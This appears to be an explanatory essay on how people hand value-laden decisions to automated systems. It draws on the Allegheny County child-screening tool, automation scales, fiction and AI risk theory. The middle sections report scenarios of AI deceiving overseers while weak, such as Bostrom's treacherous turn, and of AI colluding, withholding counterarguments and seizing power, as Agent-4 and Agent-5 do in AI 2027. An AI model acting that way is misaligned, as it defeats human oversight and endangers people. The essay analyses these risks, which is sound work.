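# How people come to hand value-laden decisions to automated systems

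## What it means to hand over a value-laden decision

People and institutions now use computer systems to carry out many of their decisions, and in some cases to make them. Most of this work is routine, but some of it includes a moral choice, such as who gets help first, and people who hand over the work hand over that choice too. The child-protection office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a well-documented example.

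The office runs a hotline for reports of suspected mistreatment of children. State law obliges it to investigate every report of abuse or severe neglect. For other reports of neglect, staff can either send an investigator to the family or close the call without a visit. Since August 2016, staff have seen a computer score before making this choice. A call screener types in the details and, with one click, receives a score that a statistical model calculates from county records, including earlier reports to the office, jail bookings and publicly funded mental health treatment. The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. The tool is meant to "support, not replace, professional judgment", according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

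A visit from the office can rescue a child, but it can also frighten and stigmatise parents who have done nothing wrong, and some visits end with a judge placing a child in foster care. County records don't show how many families the office should disturb to find one child in danger. Two supervisors who agree on every fact and on the forecast may still disagree about a visit because they differ on whether a missed child or a needless intrusion is worse. The choice is therefore a *value-laden decision*, which means that the facts alone do not settle it because it also depends on what matters and how much.

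*Delegation* means letting another person or system make or carry out a decision on one's behalf. The *principal* hands over the decision, and the *delegate* receives it. (Economists usually call the delegate the agent, a word that now has another meaning in AI.) In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), three researchers at Google DeepMind, add that delegation is more than dividing up a job, because it also transfers authority and responsibility, and someone has to answer for the outcome. In the Allegheny case, the county is the principal, and its delegates are the staff who take the calls and, for part of the work, the model.

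How large a part the system plays in the decision is open to dispute. In the department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the county denies that a machine has taken over a human decision. Staff used to search the same records by hand and struggled to make sense of them, and on the county's account the model only weights that information consistently. If that account were complete, this would be *task delegation*, in which the person has already set the aims and trade-offs and the system carries them out. In *value delegation*, the system determines which outcomes matter or how to weigh them.

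The Allegheny tool contains some of each. County officials set the cut-off for the highest-risk flag to catch as many children as possible who were at risk of fatal or near-fatal injury. The developers made other trade-offs when they designed the model. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), examined how the developers chose which facts about a family the model would use. They had set the threshold for including a fact by trial and error and called it "rather arbitrary" in a footnote, yet it could determine whether a history of public benefits or a psychiatric diagnosis affected a family's chance of an investigation. The developers also chose to show screeners the highest score of any child in the household, so a family can look dangerous because of a sibling the caller never mentioned. The ACLU treats such choices as policy made without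 democratic oversight.

The county sought outside scrutiny through public meetings and an ethical review, Dare and Gambrill's *Ethical Analysis* (2017). According to the county's summary, the review found the tool appropriate, chiefly because it was more accurate than the old practice. But somebody had to choose what the tool would predict. A system "settles" a question of value in this sense when its output commits the principal to a weighing of values that the principal never made, even if the system doesn't deliberate. Often the people who built the system did the weighing, sometimes without noticing.

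### From advice to action

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) provide the standard scale for how far a machine takes over a job. They divide the job into gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Designers can automate each of these to a different degree. For selecting a decision, the scale has ten steps. At the first, the person does everything. At the next three, the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. From the seventh step up, the computer acts without asking. These steps differ mainly in how much it reports to the person afterwards, and at the tenth it ignores the person altogether.

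Three ranges on this scale are enough for most purposes: advice, recommendation with human approval, and action without approval. Lubars and Tan (2019) used a similar shortened scale to survey the public in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*. Their four options were a person working alone, a person leading with AI help, AI leading with a person to consult or confirm, and AI alone.

A single office can be at several steps at once. In Allegheny County the computer does nearly all the gathering and analysis of records, while a person still makes the decision. How much discretion staff have depends on the risk label. Under the rules that the ACLU describes, a high-risk label leads to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it, a low-risk label brings a recommendation to close the call, and staff use their own discretion for everything in between. The high-risk default is close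 to the sixth step, but without the time limit. A supervisor can accept it by doing nothing but must act to override it, and the department documents and reviews each override.

A fixed rule can automate a decision completely. Pennsylvania requires an investigation of every report of severe neglect, so staff at the office have nothing to approve, and a computer could apply the rule unaided. That would still be pure task delegation, because legislators have already weighed the values involved and written the result in a text that anyone can read and that voters can ask them to change. A statistical score usually automates less of the decision, providing analysis or a recommendation, but it has no equivalent of the legislators' text. Its weights are derived from past records, and the value choices lie in what the developers set the model to predict and which records they let it use.

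A chatbot is lower still, since it only produces text and the user does the acting, but it can take over much of the weighing. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner may get both advice and an idea of which considerations count. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), two complex-systems researchers at the University of Zaragoza, offer a test for when this becomes delegation. A person delegates when they adopt the system's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought than they would otherwise have given it. Asking for background information does not qualify. The researchers concede that nobody yet knows how common such delegation is, because most studies record what people intend or say they do.

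An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or spending money, with few checks in between, which puts it on the upper steps. Its instructions rarely cover everything. For example, "Deal with my inbox" doesn't specify whom to answer first or whom to disappoint. Tomašev and colleagues list properties of a task that should govern how freely an agent may work, and two are especially relevant here. One is subjectivity, the extent to which success depends on preference rather than fact. They expect highly subjective tasks to need a human who specifies the values. The other is reversibility, or whether an action can be undone. An agent can revise a draft but not an email it has already sent. They write that a fully autonomous agent would have to be trusted with moral decisions, and they think present agents are badly equipped for that.

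So how high a system ranks on the scale is a poor guide to who chose the values. A rule can be applied automatically, without anyone's approval, and still reflect the values the legislature chose. Someone who consults a chatbot can take most of the values in a decision from it, even if the chatbot never acts and the user regards the decision as entirely their own.

### How a language model comes to have value leanings

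Chatbots and most current AI agents run on language models, which acquire their leanings in stages. A leaning here means a regularity in a model's answers, whether or not the model cares about anything. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text full of praise, blame and advice. The model reproduces the patterns in that text, especially those of people who write a lot. Next, people compare sample answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind they prefer. A rater who picks a gentle answer over a blunt one has a small influence on how the model treats people. Many developers also write down principles and train the model towards answers that fit them. The person who later asks for advice has no part in this process. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call the result implicit value transmission, and they cite measurements by other researchers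 that found systematic, reproducible leanings in the politics, cultural outlook and moral framing of widely used models.

### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described the problem early on in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He disputed the belief that machines produce only what their makers put in, and that the makers can therefore always step in and change a machine's course. He pointed to checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours of training and play.

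Wiener argued that a learning machine develops strategies its designer does not understand in detail, and acts faster than people can work out what it is doing. An off switch does not solve this, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because no signal reports where the limbs are. He also imagined a factory owner who has a machine maximize bottle production, and who goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If people cannot intervene in time, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want and not just a "colorful imitation of it".

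Half of this warning fits Allegheny County. The department's web page describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm, but its 2019 document specifies that the model predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Removal from home is an imperfect stand-in for harm, since some children suffer without being removed. The county reasonably argues that removal does not simply reflect the office's own habits, because a judge decides on it with lawyers on every side, and that children with higher scores also went to hospital with injuries more often. Removal may therefore be a close stand-in. The other half of the warning, about speed, hardly applies to an office where a referral takes up to an hour to process and a supervisor can overrule the flag, but it applies much better to AI agents.

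Wiener's examples also assume that the person delegating already knows what he wants, which is often untrue of value-laden decisions. The factory owner knows he does not want a warehouse full of unsold bottles and has only failed to say so, which makes his case one of task delegation gone wrong. A county that has never agreed on how many needless visits are worth making to avoid missing one child has no true purpose for the machine to imitate. Any weighing the system applies will be the first that anyone has made explicit, if it is explicit at all.

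### What agents can do unsupervised in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long human testers took. That length doubled every four months on METR's original set of tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are still rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Companies have begun to build on these abilities. *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, covers agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions.

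AI agents do less well at work that calls for judgment. METR also had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. These tests did not measure moral judgment, so they are indirect evidence at best. They do show that agents are strongest where an answer can be checked, and a value-laden decision has no correct answer to check against. An agent that runs indefinitely will face many such decisions, most of them small.

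### Where the views part

Writers disagree about where these handovers lead. Some expect gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, without any seizure of power. Critics doubt that the small steps add up to that. Another dispute is about individual decisions. Some hold that certain moral choices belong to people however well a machine performs, while others think the fair comparison is with the hurried or biased official whom the machine would assist or replace. Many institutions compromise by having the system recommend and a person approve. Whether this works depends partly on a conceptual question, whether anyone can say where carrying out a task ends and judging values begins. It also depends on largely empirical questions: what people want machines to decide, whether they rely on them more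 with use, whether the person who approves is still deciding anything, and whether an institution can take a decision back after years of leaving it to a system.

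## How gradual handover differs from takeover in fiction and in risk theory

The best-known story about losing control to machines is a revolt, which has little in common with a county office adopting a risk score. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", set the pattern. A factory sells artificial workers, people give up work and then stop having children, and governments arm the robots to fight their wars. The robots eventually revolt and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he still works with his hands. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer sole command of its nuclear missiles, on the theory that a machine will judge threats without fear or anger. The computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, fires missiles when the two governments cut the link, and announces that it will rule humanity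 for humanity's own good. In *The Terminator* (1984), another defence computer classes all people as a threat and starts a nuclear war.

All three revolts come after a handover. Čapek's humans have already handed over their work and their armies. Colossus has the missiles because the president gave them to it, and its builders sealed it inside a mountain so that nobody could interfere. In *The Terminator*, a soldier recalls that people had trusted the network to run everything they connected to it. The writers spend little time on the handover, presumably because the fighting makes better drama.

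### Stories of willing surrender

Other writers imagined machines taking over without a fight. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people destroyed nearly three centuries' worth of machinery, and fought a civil war over it, after a scholar convinced them that machines were evolving faster than any animal. He argued that machines serve people only on condition that people feed, repair and improve them, and that in this way "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master".

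In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food and music and lets them talk by screen. The Machine has no plans of its own, and nobody understands the whole of it any more. When the music falters and the bathwater starts to smell, people complain and then get used to it, and they die when the Machine breaks down.

Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) comes closest to value delegation. Its robots have one directive, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, and householders sign over their property in exchange for the service. The robots then forbid people to drive, cook or do anything else that might hurt them, and they operate on the brains of those who become unhappy. The directive doesn't specify how much freedom people should give up for a small gain in safety, so the robots decide.

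Isaac Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950) takes a kinder view. Four Machines plan the world economy, and the head of the world government notices small, inexplicable mistakes in their output. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines made them on purpose, to ease their political opponents out of influential jobs. The Machines are following a broadened version of the rule against harming people, which now protects humanity as a whole. Calvin is content with this, reasoning that economic and social forces nobody understood had always decided humanity's future, and that the Machines at least understand those forces.

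Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, provide a way to order these plots. They surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the visions of AI in them into four pairs, each a hope with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
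| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Control connects the two halves of each pair. *Colossus* is a clear case of dominance turning into uprising, because the United States wanted an unbeatable weapon. Forster's and Williamson's stories belong in the middle rows. Forster's heroine would rather see her son on a screen than travel to visit him, and Williamson's householders have nothing left to do. In both stories people get what they hoped for, which helps explain why so few resist until it is too late. *R.U.R.* moves from the row for ease to the row for uprising.

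Cave and Dihal also argue that such visions can influence how people develop, use and regulate AI, even when the visions are far removed from the technology. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal gives the example of a 100-page US Navy report that referred to Asimov's laws of robotics, which Asimov invented as a storytelling device. A regulator whose idea of AI came from *The Terminator* might watch for a hostile machine and overlook one like Forster's.

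### Why some researchers fear seizure most

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leaves humans disempowered. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces much of the argument for this possibility to two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals call for similar means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The researchers who take takeover most seriously don't base their case on AI being angry or wanting freedom. In a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips eliminates people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable material. The example resembles Wiener's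 bottle factory, except that the machine is clever enough to stop the owner from intervening.

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an AI's good behaviour offers little protection. He imagines decades in which smarter systems prove safer. Cars with better software crash less, and more precise military robots kill fewer bystanders. People who predicted disaster have been wrong repeatedly, and whole industries depend on further progress. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a closed environment, find that it cooperates, and release it. The AI strikes once it is strong enough to win, which Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*.

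An AI that shares its developers' aims will cooperate while it is weak, but so will an AI with other aims if it understands that open defiance would lead the developers to shut it down or retrain it. A good record, the usual reason for extending trust, therefore doesn't distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one. Bostrom adds that the AI need not have planned its betrayal from the start. A system told to make its sponsor happy might at first do so by being useful, then put electrodes in the sponsor's brain once it is capable enough. Earlier testing could not have revealed that plan, because the system had not yet formed it.

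Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' 2025 summary of the book. They argue that developers can't reliably specify or inspect the aims they train into an AI, so those aims will probably differ from what the developers wanted, and that an AI far better than people at science and strategy would win any conflict. Researchers at their institute, MIRI, also expect an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, according to MIRI's *The Problem*. A review in Lawfare objects that the book doesn't settle how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong ones would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

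The last of these matters most here because handover would happen in that period. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in 2025, gives one possible answer.

### How officials ease the seizure in AI 2027

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it develops increasingly capable models. People are reluctant at first to let an AI buy anything without checking, but automatic small purchases become normal as the systems prove reliable. By mid-2027, OpenBrain's managers are asking a model called Agent-3 how to allocate resources and handle the government. They are sceptical, but its record on short-term decisions persuades them. That record is little evidence of how well it makes long-term decisions, and Agent-3 also tends to tell people what they want to hear.

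Its successor, Agent-4, has aims of its own. The company's safety researchers find evidence that it is working against them and ask the company to stop using it. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to continue, because a Chinese competitor is two months behind. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. By December, senior officials and members of Congress talk to Agent-5 for hours every day. It gives them excellent advice but leaves out some of the arguments against its interests. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always grant it. Military leaders put aside their discomfort at removing people from the chain of command because China seems to be doing the same.

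In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs secretly make a deal and merge into one system, while political leaders remain in charge in name only. The system gets permission to expand its factories into areas where people live. In mid-2030, when the remaining people are in its way, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

"AI 2027" places the loss of control much earlier than the killing. It calls December 2027 probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. For the next two and a half years, the AIs get nearly everything they need by asking for it. According to the paper, the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

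The scenario illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show that it is likely. Kokotajlo and his co-authors admit that much of it is guesswork, and they wrote a second ending in which people slow down and stay in control. Their premise of a single dominant company soon looked doubtful. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the same group, the AI Futures Project, starts from early 2026, when several companies were competing for the lead, and gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. Competing AIs might expose one another's schemes, but they might also collude, as the American and Chinese systems do in the original scenario.

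### Kasirzadeh on decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh thinks the focus on AI seizing control has led to too narrow a view of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. What she calls the *decisive* hypothesis is that a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe in an abrupt, large-scale event. Her *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions slowly weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

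In a decisive catastrophe, the damage comes from a single AI whose reach extends almost everywhere, and each gain it makes makes the next one easier. An accumulative catastrophe involves many AI systems that damage different parts of society, and the damage in one part aggravates the damage in another. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

Her example is set in 2040, when fake videos have ruined public debate, states and companies watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, and governments can't coordinate a response because people no longer believe what they hear. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. People misuse AI throughout, but no AI system tries to take power.

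One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites the Covid-19 pandemic. The pandemic showed how fast a local crisis can spread, but the world's economies and governments survived it, so it is poor evidence that such a crisis would be irreversible.

Kasirzadeh's distinction usefully separates slow causes from fast ones, but accumulative catastrophe is different from gradual handover. Most of the harm in her example comes from attacks, surveillance and unemployment, and little from people letting machines decide. Her example also ends in a visible breakdown, whereas in a gradual handover everything may keep running while human influence shrinks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this outcome, and Krook (2025) also expects it, according to Jedlička's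 *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026).

### The passage that Bill Joy made known

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought an early account of such a handover to a wide public. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, had found the passage in a preprint of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. Kaczynski had published the passage as FC (1995), in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, a manifesto that *The Washington Post* printed after he threatened to send another bomb. Joy called his actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage.

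Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. If people keep control of the machines, he argues, a tiny elite will hold it and will no longer need anyone else's labour. If the machines make their own decisions, humanity is at their mercy. He argues that people might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. He does not expect people to hand over power voluntarily or machines to seize it.

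In a gradual handover, people let machines make more decisions because the results are better. The decisions needed to keep society running then become so complex that people can no longer make them intelligently. By that stage, turning the machines off would amount to suicide, and the machines are in effective control.

The first step is weaker when the decisions are value-laden. "Better results" is a good reason to hand over a decision if everyone agrees on what counts as better. People agree on that for train crashes, but not for needless visits in Allegheny County. Such disagreement might slow the drift, because some people will object however the machine weighs the outcomes. It might also go unnoticed, if officials assume that better forecasts mean better decisions. Kaczynski doesn't consider either possibility.

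The last step is also open to question, since people can depend on a system without losing control of it. Cities would be in serious trouble without electricity, yet governments still regulate power companies and engineers still know how to run the grid. Kaczynski's argument depends on the second step, in which people lose the ability to make the decisions themselves, but he gives no evidence for it in the passage.

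When Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis tried to reassure him about Kurzweil's prediction that humans will merge with robots. He said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. But in Kaczynski's account, people lose control by getting used to each change.

### Rivals, or stages of one process?

Takeover and handover differ on most of the points that matter for prevention.

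| | Takeover | Gradual handover |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | AI systems, against people's wishes | People and institutions, one decision at a time |
| Does the AI need hostile aims? | It needs aims that conflict with people's, though not hatred | No; a system with no aims of its own is enough |
| Speed | The decisive act is fast, though preparation may take years | Years or decades, often without a decisive date |
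| Warning signs | Deception in tests, sabotage, attempts to gain access; a capable AI may hide them | Approval as a formality, lost skills, decisions that nobody can explain; all visible, but easy to mistake for convenience |
| Where one could intervene | Mainly before developers build or release a system strong enough to win | At each new delegation, while people can still do the work themselves |

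Gradual handover and takeover can be treated as alternative outcomes. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects gradual disempowerment if developers succeed in aligning AI with its users and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. If they fail, he thinks disaster could come earlier and faster. On this view, preventing takeover would not solve the problem of gradual handover.

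The division is less clean in *AI 2027*, where handover makes takeover easier but isn't strictly necessary. *AI 2027* suggests that Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup at the end of 2027, but that people could probably still switch it off, so it prefers to gain power through existing institutions. Seizing power would be much riskier for Agent-5 if officials didn't rely on it. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably consider handover even less necessary, because they expect a sufficiently capable AI to win whether or not anyone trusts it.

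Handover can also happen without takeover. Forster's Machine does not seize power, and neither would a county's model if supervisors stopped overriding its flags. The two dangers are therefore separate, but they can occur as stages of one process, with handover first. The reverse order makes little sense, since an AI that has already seized power doesn't need people to delegate to it.

Asimov's Machines have features from both columns of the table. People willingly gave them control of the economy, and the Machines mean well, but they secretly use their position to weaken their opponents. Nobody asked them to weigh a few careers against the good of humanity. Whether that counts as a seizure depends on how much authority people originally gave them, which the humans in the story never defined.

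The overlap also affects which precautions are worth taking. Kasirzadeh recommends central control over the most advanced systems, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, together with a network of bodies that watch for accumulating damage in particular sectors. Tests for hidden aims belong with the central controls and do little to limit handover. Passing them may even speed it up, by giving officials one more reason to stop checking a system's advice. Keeping staff who can do the work without the system helps against both takeover and handover, because they can reject bad advice from a harmless system and make it possible to switch off a hostile one.

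## The view that gradual handover ends in loss of control, and its critics

Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual handover could lead people to lose their influence permanently, even if every AI system does what its owner asks, and that this could end in human extinction. Their argument starts with why institutions have treated people tolerably well so far.

### Why institutions have needed people

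Kulveit and colleagues extend the term "alignment", which usually describes AI systems, to how well economies and states satisfy what people want. People keep institutions aligned partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on human work and thought, so an institution that ruins its people tends to fail. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the deliberate acts, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

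Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and because the buyer earns money by working too. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025, labour's share of GDP had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. The economy therefore relied mostly on human wants for demand and human work for supply.

States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. An economy that runs on educated workers gives a government reason to pay for schools, and an army drawn from the whole population gives it reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with "rentier states", whose governments live largely on oil revenue or similar income and have less need to listen to their citizens. Human staff also act as a check, because police officers can refuse an order and officials apply rules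 with some discretion. A supervisor in Allegheny County who overrides a high-risk flag uses a little of that discretion.

Culture has depended on people too, since ideas and customs could spread only through them. A custom that destroyed the community practising it usually died out as well, which put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become.

### What changes when AI can do the work

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to more complex ones. AI may also be able to do the work people would move on to. Wages would then stop being the main way money reaches people, and households would lose purchasing power unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

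Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures on companies to replace human workers with AI. A firm whose managers check every decision will fall behind a rival that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers. The rival can also copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, while a new employee needs years of training. Employers owe their human workers minimum wages, safe conditions and social security contributions, and AI brings few such costs. Once people expect a job to disappear, fewer of them train for it, even before any handover takes place. If a county expected software to replace its call screeners and stopped training new ones, it would later have nobody able to judge whether the software was any good.

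Rivalry with other countries and the prospect of cheaper administration push governments towards using AI. They may also like AI officials because these take no bribes and never refuse an order on grounds of conscience. Elections could continue while politicians came to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. They would keep the formal right to decide but lose *real authority*, meaning effective control over the decision.

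In culture, AI systems already write, recommend and keep people company. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney and journalists wrote about them, so the character entered the training data for later models. Models from other companies could then adopt it after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the character had spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

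Culture is especially important for value-laden decisions because it shapes what people want. If people learn what counts as fair from AI-written material, they may approve of how an AI system weighs values because it matches what they learned, which would make their approval a weak check on the system.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people live comfortably, perhaps better than now, but have less and less influence over what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice, since growth could be high, crime low and public services excellent.

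### Why the usual checks might fail

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can work against people as well as protect them. The state may restrain companies, and public opinion may restrain the state, but companies can also use their money to sway both. The tobacco industry did so for decades, and companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same.

Attempts to fix the problem can also move it elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Owning shares wouldn't necessarily protect them either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

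A country could keep people in charge and accept slower growth, but if others didn't do the same, the strongest economies might end up in the countries where people had the least say. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the more reason companies have to get around it. They think people can still intervene, but write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

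### Which premises are empirical

Most of the argument rests on claims that evidence could support or undermine, though some of that evidence lies in the future.

| Premise | Type of claim | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Historical | Whether governments and companies that need people less also treat them worse |
| AI will be able to replace people in nearly all cognitive work | Forecast | Performance in real jobs, including work without checkable answers |
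| Competition punishes those who keep people in charge | Empirical, and likely to vary by sector | Whether human oversight costs more than the errors it prevents |
| Losses in one area spread faster than people can correct them | Empirical, and the hardest to test | Whether past losses of influence spread or provoked a correction |
| Losing influence is a catastrophe even for people who live well | Value judgement | No measurement could settle it |

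The historical premise has some support, but rentier states vary. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlive the need that helped create them. Rich countries also spend heavily on retired people, who no longer work or fight. But retired people vote, and workers expect to retire, so this spending doesn't show how a state would treat a population in which almost nobody worked.

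The premise about competition is weaker for public bodies than for companies. No rival child-protection office can take Allegheny County's cases by working faster. Budget cuts could still push the county to hand over more decisions, but voters and officials can refuse more easily than a company with thin profit margins can.

### Christiano on what machines can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a different way of reaching a similar outcome. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it works best where someone can measure success. It is easier to train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes than to make people safer, and easier to raise a customer's satisfaction score than to help the customer live well. As the technology improves, society becomes much better at reaching measurable goals but hardly any better at pursuing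 others. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Christiano warns that this ability to "get what we can measure" could cause "a slow-rolling catastrophe".

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people care about. The Allegheny model, for example, uses foster-care placement as a proxy for harm to a child. People can correct a bad proxy once they notice how it differs from what they care about, and Christiano expects that to work for a while. Eventually, he thinks, the systems will become too complex for people to find those differences unaided. People will then need machine learning to make the corrections too, and will have to judge those corrections by another measurable standard.

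His account explains how the weighing of values can pass to machines without anyone choosing it, even if people keep their jobs, because whatever nobody can measure gets little or no weight. In Allegheny County, records show when a child returns to hospital but mostly don't show when a needless visit humiliates a parent. A model trained on those records can learn to predict hospital returns but won't account for the humiliation, however much residents care about it.

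Christiano also warns that training may produce systems with "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, and that these could cause sudden breakdowns. This part of his essay is closer to the takeover stories than the part about proxies, which does not depend on systems trying to gain influence.

### Krook on the price of keeping a decision

Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that people could gradually lose control even to an AI that is much more intelligent than they are and acts in humanity's best interests. In his scenario, as the AI improves, people who insist on deciding alone get worse results, whether they are choosing a job or a partner or running a company. They can keep their autonomy and accept those results, or they can do as the AI advises.

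Krook compares this with a conservatorship, in which a court puts an adult who cannot manage their own affairs under a guardian's care. He imagines the whole human race in that position, for its own good. Institutions would come to prefer the machine's faster and better decisions and would resist people who wanted to decide for themselves. Without practice, people would lose the skill of deciding, so the case for a guardian would grow stronger every year.

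The argument rests on two assumptions that seem to conflict. Krook holds that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy, and compares people who accept such a trade to the "happy slaves" whom American slave owners invoked to defend slavery. He also says it will become illogical for people to decide for themselves when this gives worse results. But if autonomy is worth more than any reward, keeping the decision is logical even then. The two assumptions are consistent only if people judge each decision by its immediate result and overlook what they lose over thousands of decisions. Krook thinks people do behave this way, and says they give up liberty too eagerly for convenience.

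Krook's appeal to worse results has the same problem as Kaczynski's appeal to better ones, so the pressure Krook describes should be weaker in value-laden decisions. It could still affect those decisions if people learned to trust AI in cases where it was plainly right, such as finding a shorter route, and carried that trust over.

### Jedlička on conflict and resistance

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the main fault in such scenarios is that society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He finds that in both Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms, each loss makes the next more likely and nothing counteracts the process. He blames a style of social theory that studies systems and their links but neglects conflict and the choices of groups and individuals. He considers the result close to technological determinism,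 the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it.

He finds reasons for doubt in history. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Their decision depends on how they interpret the technology, and even a wrong interpretation can have large effects. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their livelihoods may organise against it before it has taken many.

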